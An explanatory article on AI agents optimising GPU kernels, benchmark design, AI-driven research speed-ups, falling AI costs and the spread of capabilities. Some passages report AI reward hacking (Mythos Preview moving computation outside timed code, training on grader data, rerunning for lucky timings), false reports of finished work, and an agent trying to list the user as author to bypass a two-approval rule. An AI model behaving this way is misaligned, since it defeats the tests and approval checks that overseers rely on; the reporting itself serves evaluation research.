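AI coding agents now write some of the kernels and serving code that such checks have to cover. They have set speed records, partly because a computer can score each attempt without human help. Whole models have sped up much less so far, and researchers disagree about how much these gains will speed up AI development.

### A loop with a clear score

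*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The agent receives a plain PyTorch version of an operation, the input sizes that matter, a limit on numerical error and an empty template. It writes a kernel and compiles it, using any error messages to fix the code. Once the kernel compiles, an evaluator runs it on test inputs, compares the results with PyTorch's and times it. The agent can also run a profiler, a tool that shows where the time goes. It then revises the kernel and submits it again, for up to 350 turns, and the evaluator keeps the fastest version that passed every check.

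If a change cuts a kernel's running time from 10 microseconds to 9, the agent can measure the improvement within seconds. Few research questions can be answered that quickly. Testing a new training method, for example, may take weeks of computing.

The feedback makes a large difference. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 one attempt at each of 210 operations without showing it any results, and 41% of its kernels were correct. With five such attempts per operation, it solved 57%. In Claude Code, where it could compile and test its work for up to 30 minutes, it solved 87%. The drawback is that agents can use many tokens. Those specialised in kernels used about 5 million for each operation they solved.

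KernelBench, an influential 2025 benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, has 250 tasks at three levels of difficulty and scores models on whether their kernels are correct and faster than PyTorch's. Frontier models now do well on the easiest level, which consists of single operations. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 such tasks. On 22 of them, its kernel also beat the fastest PyTorch version, with a median speed-up of 1.24 times.

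Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve kept a collection of programs instead of a single draft. Gemini models proposed changes to the best programs, an evaluator scored the results, and the highest-scoring programs became the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

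### Anthropic's speed-up tests

Anthropic has given successive Claude models a program that trains a small language model and asked them to make it faster. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, made it about 3 times as fast on average, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average, according to its own *System Card* (April 2026). Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

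The exact figures are less certain than they look. According to the Mythos 5 card, earlier runs used different types of processor, which affected the times. The card also lists Mythos Preview's original score as 42 instead of 52. Anthropic repeated the test in June 2026 on a single type of processor, with about 30 trials per model. The table gives those results, along with each model's best speed-up on a separate kernel-optimisation task.

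| Model | Training code, average | Kernel task, best |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0× | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8× | 190× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8× | 399× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7× | 372× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6× | not listed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 431× |

For the kernel task, Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of human work, 200-fold with 8 hours and 300-fold with 40 hours. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both exceeded 300-fold.

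A model's score also depends on its tools and on how long it keeps working. Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup on the kernel task with an experimental set of tools, more than twice its result with the standard ones. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 on the training code because it usually judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up work and stopped.

Anthropic didn't run these tests for Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the highest human marks on many of them. The model's *System Card* (2026) includes findings from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR tested models on a restricted version of a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the models on similar tasks.

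### Why the multiples are so large

The size of a speed-up depends on the starting code as well as the final code. Suppose the original program in the kernel task takes 1,000 microseconds. By Anthropic's reference points, an expert would cut that to 5 microseconds in 8 hours of work and to 3.3 microseconds in 40. A model that achieves a 400-fold speed-up would cut it to 2.5 microseconds, a quarter less than the expert's result after 40 hours. If the original program had taken 10 microseconds, the same final code would be only a 4-fold speed-up.

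Most of the speedup therefore comes from removing waste that an expert would remove in a day. Production code has much less waste left, so the 41% speedup that Sul and colleagues achieved on Cursor's training system was a notable result for a team of specialists.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same LLM-generated GPU kernels with two baselines. On the median operation, GPT-5.5's kernels were 3.06 times as fast as the code that torch.compile generates, but only 0.85 times as fast as the kernels that Alibaba and others use to serve models. Using GPT-5.5's kernels would therefore usually slow those services down.

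### High scores without faster code

A model can also raise its score without making the program faster. In Anthropic's training test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed part only had to look up the finished answer. In another test, it found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the published scores, and people checked every attempt that got a top score.

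On an ordinary work task, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, yet recorded one run of 7.473 as a new best, a supposed gain of only 1.4%. That run was about two standard deviations faster than the median. If the times follow a bell curve, chance would produce three or four such runs in 160. Reporting the median of a fixed number of runs removes the incentive to keep rerunning the code in search of a fast result.

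Weak correctness checks can reward code that doesn't do the work. KernelBench accepts 16-bit results that differ from the right answer by up to about 0.01. In one of its softmax tasks, each row has 393,216 numbers that add up to 1. They average about 0.0000025, so an output of all zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros pass on 4 of the 60 tasks they examined. One kernel in their own results seemed to be 283 times as fast as PyTorch but had written only 0.3% of its output. Another, which they considered their best result for two days, seemed 1.74 times as fast, but it had applied softmax to small chunks instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1.

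They recommend measuring the error relative to the size of the correct numbers, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties, such as whether a softmax row adds up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

Some agents get the right answer by calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel. Qwen3.7-Max passed 85% of Yang and colleagues' correctness tests, but code in the required language accounted for only 44% of the running time. Zang and colleagues detect this by running each program a second time with its kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output stays the same, the kernel did not contribute to it. Their checks caught 43 such shortcuts among submissions from models that had no test feedback.

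### Tests on production kernels

In 2026, several groups built harder benchmarks from the software that companies use to serve models. Zang and colleagues took operations from PyTorch, vLLM and cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 did in Claude Code on an A100. Each speed is an average over the correct kernels.

| Source of the operations | Correct | Speed relative to the original |
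|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 0.86× |
| vLLM | 68% | 1.02× |
| cuBLAS | 94% | 0.51× |

The agent could nearly always write a working replacement for cuBLAS, but the replacement ran at about half the speed. It had more trouble getting vLLM's specialised operations right, though the kernels that worked were about as fast as the originals. Results on one maker's chips may not carry over to another's. A specialised agent called AutoKernel solved 87% of the PyTorch operations on Nvidia's chips but only 25% on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX.

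Yang and colleagues tested six AI agents on writing kernels for 30 operations taken from recordings of Alibaba's live services. They made the test difficult on purpose by requiring a programming language that was almost absent from the agents' training data. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got 92% and 91% of the cases right, but no agent beat the production kernels on the median operation. Opus 4.7 came closest, at 0.99 times their speed. The agents did best on operations limited by memory bandwidth, where Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the roofline. It typically reached less than 1% on operations limited by arithmetic, which need careful tiling and scheduling.

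Agents with more time and better tools can beat production kernels. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) tested five agents on 132 operations on a B200 GPU. Three typically worked for 6 to 12 hours on each operation. Four of the five wrote kernels that were correct and faster than the production ones for 89–95% of the operations, with average speed-ups of 1.6 to 6.6 times.

Those kernels did much worse inside complete models. Oliaro and colleagues put each agent's winning kernels into 11 models, in two versions per agent, and only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Some kernels contained code that torch.compile couldn't process, and others crashed on input sizes not covered by the separate tests. After the testers removed the faulty kernels, the average speed-up across models was at most 1.25 times. For language models, speed stayed within 6% of the production version.

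Planning and review helped more than speed. The agent KDA runs the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds planning and review steps. After the removals, KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's worked in six, although Claude Code had done at least as well when the testers examined each kernel separately.

Newer models still miss designs that experts know. Li and colleagues gave agents explanations of how experts approach each of 26 operations, but not the experts' code. With these explanations, the kernels written by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran 47% faster on average. One of the operations belongs to the Muon optimiser, which updates a large rectangular matrix in five steps. The direct method needs ten multiplications that involve the large matrix. The experts' method needs four, because it does most of its computation on smaller square matrices.

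### Amdahl's law

Even a perfect kernel speeds up only the part of the program that uses it. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If a part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours and one kernel accounts for 10 of them. Making that kernel ten times as fast cuts its share to 1 hour and the run to 91 hours, so the run is about 10% faster. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the run would still take 90 hours. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also explains why AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster but saved only 1% of the training time. The kernel must have originally taken up roughly a twentieth of that time.

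Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of a real model's running time AI-written kernels could plausibly improve. In language models, most of the time went to existing libraries for matrix multiplication and attention, which the researchers counted as already optimal. That left 9–17% of the running time for agents to improve. If agents did as well on that part as GPT-5.6 did on a set of recommendation-system tasks, a language model would take only 1.3–2.5% less time to run. The possible saving is larger for recommendation systems. In one of them, kernels that agents could improve took 58% of the time, and the estimated saving was 8.6%.

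These estimates for language models are probably too low. Attention can still be made faster, since the agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* produced kernels that average 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4. If attention takes a ninth of the running time, a speedup of that size would save another 3.5% of the total. Agarwal and colleagues also used only two A100s, so their measurements include little of the time that chips in a large cluster spend exchanging data. Cursor's 41% gain came from reducing that kind of delay. Agents that improve whole training systems could therefore save much more than agents that replace one kernel at a time.

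### Whether faster code speeds up AI progress

If AI developers use these savings to build better models, those models might write still faster code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that it hasn't reached this point and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

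Making research staff more productive may not speed up a project by the same factor, because experiments still take time to run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of human work and five of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the staff four times as productive, their work takes 1.25 weeks and the project takes 6.25, which is 1.6 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the five weeks of waiting would remain, so the project would be only twice as fast.

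Anthropic used a similar argument when it assessed Mythos Preview. On average, its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because testing promising ideas takes computing power and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a 4-fold gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

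The 4-fold figure may be too high, since METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains. Anthropic also followed up on several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic's results on a large set of benchmarks are harder to interpret. They improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic attributes the jump to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, but keeps the details secret. If AI had caused the jump and its effects were compounding, the next models should have moved further and further above the old trend. Instead, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stayed above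 it by about the same margin.

The feedback may also be stronger, because faster software shortens the experiments as well as the human work. If agents made the experiments in the example run twice as fast, the project would take 3.75 weeks, making it 2.7 times as fast instead of 1.6. Oliaro and colleagues measured gains well short of a twofold speedup in whole models, but their agents replaced individual kernels and didn't redesign the systems around them.

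Estimates based on current staff may stop applying once AI can do the remaining human tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The available measurements could miss the start of such a change, because a model's benchmark results reflect the tools used to build it, not what it will do for its successors. By September 2026, Anthropic reported early signs of possible acceleration and less confidence in its assessment, although it still saw no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. Pretraining has also improved faster since early 2026, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

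The disagreement depends largely on whether agents can learn to do research whose results can't be scored quickly. METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong where feedback is clear and plentiful, but below expert level at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic still considers the risk of speeding up other developers serious enough to restrict such help in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

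As agents take over more of this work, developers also have to rely more on what the agents report. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses its own staff made of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. In nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. One code change needed two human approvals because an agent had written it. The model tried to list the user as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it.

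## How fast costs are falling, and why

Faster code lowers the cost of each token. What a finished piece of work costs also depends on the chips, the model and how much text the model writes:

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{\text{price per chip-hour}}{\text{tokens per chip-hour}} \times \text{tokens per task}$$

Shan and colleagues put the cost of running DeepSeek-V4 on a GB300 rack at $0.156 per million output tokens, with speculative decoding and 50 tokens per second for each user. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer costs about 0.016 cents. If a model reasoned for 20,000 tokens at the same cost per token, the answer would cost 0.31 cents.

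| Change | Price per chip-hour | Tokens per chip-hour | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels | Same | More | Same |
| Better serving engine | Same | More, through fuller batches and reused prompts | Same |
| Newer chips | Usually higher | More | Same |
| Fewer active parameters | Same | More | More, if the model needs extra attempts |
| Better training | Same | More, if a smaller model can now do the task | Fewer, if the model needs less reasoning or fewer attempts |

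The price per chip-hour includes the profit margins of the chip maker and the cloud company, and the company that sells the model adds its own margin to the cost per task.

The factors that determine cost can move in opposite directions. A chip that is twice as fast but rents for 1.5 times as much cuts the cost of a given computation by only a quarter. A model that costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens makes each task 50% more expensive.

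### The price of a fixed score

The most recent broad estimate comes from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost over time of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives an average price fall of 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold per year. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold per year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

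Roodman and Bye measured the cost per question, so their estimate covers every term in the identity as well as the margins. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The cost fell 725-fold, compared with the roughly 47-fold fall that the average rate would give over 18 months.

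Other estimates vary widely, partly because they hold different things fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also used Epoch AI's benchmark data and found a slower fall than Roodman and Bye did. It cites the two earlier estimates in the middle of this table:

| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price at a fixed level of performance | 5- to 10-fold |
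| Earlier Epoch AI analysis | Price per token at a fixed score | 10- to 1,000-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of a correct answer on two maths tests | 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold |
| Latent Space | Price at a fixed rating by users | About 100-fold |

The last figure is converted from a 1,000-fold fall in cost over 18 months for models at GPT-4's level, reported in Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*. Estimates based on the price per token leave out the last term of the identity, the number of tokens used, so a model that reasons at length can look cheaper than it is.

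Benchmarks also leave out some of the costs of real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company using AI also pays for retries and for people to check the results, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall came from investors covering AI companies' losses, which can lower prices even when the cost of serving the models doesn't fall.

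### Why the total doesn't divide neatly

Dividing the fall in AI prices by the improvement in chips leaves a remainder that may not all be due to software. If AI chips deliver 37% more performance per dollar each year, a 13-fold annual fall in price leaves a factor of about 9.5. Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing in general. If they compared logarithmic rates, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of 8.5. For the 5- to 10-fold fall in *The Price of Progress*, a 37% improvement in chips leaves a factor of 3.6 to 7.3.

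These remainders combine software efficiency with changes in model design, training data and margins. They also include some of the hardware's contribution, because arithmetic per dollar doesn't count the faster memory that speeds up decode.

Improvements also amplify each other, so there is more than one correct way to divide the credit for a combined gain. Suppose a new chip runs existing 8-bit software twice as fast as the old chip. Switching to 4-bit numbers makes the old chip only 1.25 times as fast, because the switch only saves memory traffic. It makes the new chip twice as fast, because that chip can also do arithmetic in 4 bits. Both changes together give a fourfold gain. If a company buys the chip first, the chip and the software each seem to contribute a factor of 2. If it changes the software first, the software seems to contribute a factor of 1.25 and the chip a factor of 3.2.

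Prices can also fall because profit margins shrink. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. But software for a new model also improves most in its first months, which would produce the same pattern, so price data alone can't separate the two effects.

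Headlines about falling AI prices can easily overstate software's contribution. Latent Space, for example, reported that the cost of GPT-5.4-level performance fell 13-fold in four months because GPT-5.6 had optimised its own serving. But the price cuts that followed were between 20% and 80%, and even an 80% cut is only a fivefold fall. At least a factor of 2.6 therefore came from something else, such as a smaller model matching the older one. OpenAI may also have lowered its margin.

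### Software gains on the same chips

Running one model on one type of chip before and after a software update avoids most of these problems. Shan and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200, using vLLM and holding the speed for each user at 50 tokens per second. On the model's release day, the chips produced 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt. About six weeks later, on 5 June, they produced nearly 500,000.

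Each B200 takes about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's overhead, so a megawatt runs about 460 of them. Output per chip rose from about 650 to nearly 1,085 tokens per second. Rent and power use stayed the same, so the cost per token fell by about 40%. Shan and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to software, crediting better kernels for the experts, wider expert parallelism, the handling of 4-bit weights and scheduling.

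SGLang's throughput on the B300 tripled in less than a week. Its developers replaced the separate kernels for each expert with a single large one and spread the experts over four chips instead of eight. On GB300 racks, which have fast links between many more chips, they spread the experts over 16 chips instead of eight. They also raised the number of prefill workers for each decode worker from one or two to between four and twelve. Finding the right arrangement takes trial and error on each system, and a new model's users benefit only after this is done.

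These gains can't continue at the same pace. A 1.67-fold improvement every six weeks would compound to more than 80-fold in a year, which would take most systems far past the roofline.

Amdahl's law explains much of the slowdown. Suppose a decode step takes 100 milliseconds at launch, and one operation without a proper kernel takes up 80 of them. Making that operation ten times as fast cuts the step to 28 milliseconds, so the model runs 3.6 times as fast. If engineers then make a 10-millisecond operation ten times as fast, the step falls to 19 milliseconds, and the model speeds up by a further factor of less than 1.5. AMD's 100-fold improvement on the same model was possible because so much of its launch-day software was fallback code.

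The next model may use new operations, and engineers then have to optimize the software again. Part of the efficiency gained after a launch therefore only restores what they had already reached on the previous model. To measure lasting progress in serving software, researchers would have to compare models after their software had matured, or test an old model on new software long after its release.

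### Getting more from each training run

The cost of training has a similar identity:

$$\text{cost of a run} = \text{price per chip-hour} \times \frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{operations per chip-hour}}$$

Compute efficiency is the model performance gained per unit of money spent on computation. Better kernels and training systems improve it by raising utilisation, so that each chip does more useful operations per hour. Better data and model designs improve it by reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given performance. Researchers who study "algorithmic progress" mostly measure this second effect, so their estimates can miss much of what faster kernels contribute.

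Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model design in small experiments. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In the largest training runs, six years of better data cut the computation needed for the same score 12-fold, while better model design cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold per year.

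DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 330,000 times as much computation as Patel and Han's largest runs, so their result may not carry over to large models. They expect careful data filtering to matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from text of mixed quality. They also think the main value of many model and kernel improvements, including FlashAttention, was to make very large runs possible, a benefit that tests with small models can't show.

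*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the most important gains appear only at large scale. Josephson's team reviewed the history of several model families and tested some improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters. FlashAttention and two improvements to the model's design together gave the equivalent of 3.5 times as much computation. Multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache, gave no gain in training. The largest gains, of 10- to 50-fold or more, came from the Transformer and its derivatives and required large amounts of computation.

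Josephson estimates that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all past gains. The experiments can't establish that figure, because the team classified many advances from the literature without testing them at several sizes.

One of Josephson's examples is easier to check. DeepSeek-V3 needed 2.788 million H800-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B needed about 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, or 11 times as many. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and Llama uses all 405 billion, also a factor of 11. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, the 6ND rule implies that V3's mixture-of-experts design is enough to explain a gap of that size without better kernels, although better kernels did help V3's slower chips keep up.

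Scale also affects how companies should measure efficiency gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times at a fixed scale. The rest of the apparent gain comes from the increase in computation.

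Davidson asks whether software could keep AI improving quickly with no growth in hardware. The larger figure would make this look more likely than it is. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure every few months, because training runs don't grow much in that time. It would be much larger if they compared methods across a 1,000-fold increase in scale. Industry rumours put efficiency gains at tenfold a year, and Davidson guesses that companies calculate this from measurements a few months apart. The data needed to check this aren't public.

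### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, data that companies usually keep secret. OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed pretraining loss as a common measure of progress.

The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.34. A perfect prediction would give a loss of 0.

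*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares the losses of 13 models on the same set of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric average) probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

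This is surprising because scaling usually brings diminishing returns, with each tenfold increase in computation lowering the loss by less than the last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are individually harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the early years look flatter, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape but doesn't rule it out.

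Models kept improving during the years when loss stayed flat, so loss leaves out much of their progress. In Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

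METR's analysis can place the acceleration in pretraining because the tests used base models, before reinforcement learning or agent tools could affect the results. It can't show how much of the acceleration came from software, because the public chart plots loss against date without giving the computation used for each model. A company could have produced the same curve with larger runs, better data, new designs or some combination.

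*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. If OpenAI solved its training problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once and then used computing power it previously couldn't use, the loss would fall steeply without any lasting increase in the pace of research. The writer doesn't claim to know this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

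If so, the steep line is partly a delayed catch-up and should flatten. But it may stay steep if AI systems are already speeding up the research. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI-assisted breakthroughs in training methods could come in quick succession as early as 2027. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Evidence from other companies is still limited. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's curve in December, and it also shows loss falling over time. Mowshowitz cautions that differences in tokens and training data make scores hard to compare between companies. Spending on computing is roughly tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but those totals don't show how much went into any one pretraining run.

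Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against the number of training operations. That plot would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data and designs, but it wouldn't show the effect of faster kernels, which let a company run more operations on the same chips. OpenAI would also have to publish the chip-hours for each run to show how much faster kernels contributed.

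## Who can train and run capable models as costs fall

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect lowers the price of a fixed capability, so small developers can train models that only large ones could afford before. The performance effect gives each developer a better model for the same money, so the largest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first.

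Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell nearly 4-fold a year on average.

Suppose training a model with a new capability initially costs $100 million, and compute efficiency triples every year. The table shows how much effective computation three developers with fixed budgets can buy, relative to the amount the capability requires. A developer can afford the capability when this value reaches 1.

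| Year | Cost of the capability | $100 million developer | $10 million developer | $1 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | $33 million | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 2 | $11 million | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 5 | $0.4 million | 243 | 24 | 2.4 |

The $10 million developer gets the capability after 2.1 years and the $1 million developer after 4.2. By year 3, however, the largest developer has 27 times the effective computation it started with, and still ten times as much as the next. If one developer spends R times as much as another and efficiency grows g-fold a year, the smaller one is behind by

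$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

If efficiency grew 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the $10 million developer would still have a tenfold disadvantage in computation but would be about one year behind instead of two.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this delay the critical period, because governments and companies can use it to prepare for a dangerous capability. Some specialised models may have no such delay, because they are cheap to train from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

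The example assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone has equal access to improvements, and developers use only models they trained themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others. If the largest developer in the example increased its spending 3.6-fold each year, a rival with a fixed budget would fall about half a year further behind each year.

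### Improvements that small developers can't use

Secrecy gives developers unequal access to efficiency improvements. Suppose efficiency still triples each year for the largest developer but only doubles for everyone else. After three years, the capability costs the others $12.5 million instead of $3.7 million. The largest developer then has 34 times as much effective computation as the $10 million developer, instead of ten times as much.

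Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much companies' secret methods contribute to their models' performance. They compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the computation used to train them. Among the best models, computation explained 80–90% of the differences in performance, so secret methods contributed little to their lead.

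Methods mattered more below the frontier. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Industry-wide methods and company-specific ones contributed about equally to this fall, though that split comes from comparing only two models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. The study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates for the largest closed models. It also counts computation with the 6ND rule, which doesn't account for faster kernels, so a company with secret kernels would appear to have bought more computation.

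Some published improvements also help large developers more than small ones. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that, at 2023 training budgets, better algorithms had made training about 3,400 times as efficient since 2012. For very small runs, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips. The 3,400-fold estimate is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

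*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for this pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because their budgets were growing. If so, researchers with fixed budgets might find more improvements that help small developers.

### The argument for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large developers will eventually lose most of their advantage anyway. "Meek" models are those that people train or run on small budgets. The argument allows the gap in computation to keep growing, but each further increase in computation improves a model less. It uses a scaling law for the loss L, a model's prediction error, after effective computation C:

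$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

However large C becomes, the loss never falls below 1.7. Two developers start with $1,000 each. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. One developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. The formula then gives these losses:

| Year | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
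|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though by year 10 one developer spends 336,000 times as much as the other. Secrecy would slow this convergence but not stop it, as long as some improvements keep reaching everyone.

A small gap in loss can still be a large gap in usefulness. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had similar losses but very different capability scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, shows that convergence depends on the metric. Scores with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, always converge. If growth is reasonably smooth, scores without a limit converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of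 computation. Many useful quantities grow faster than that.

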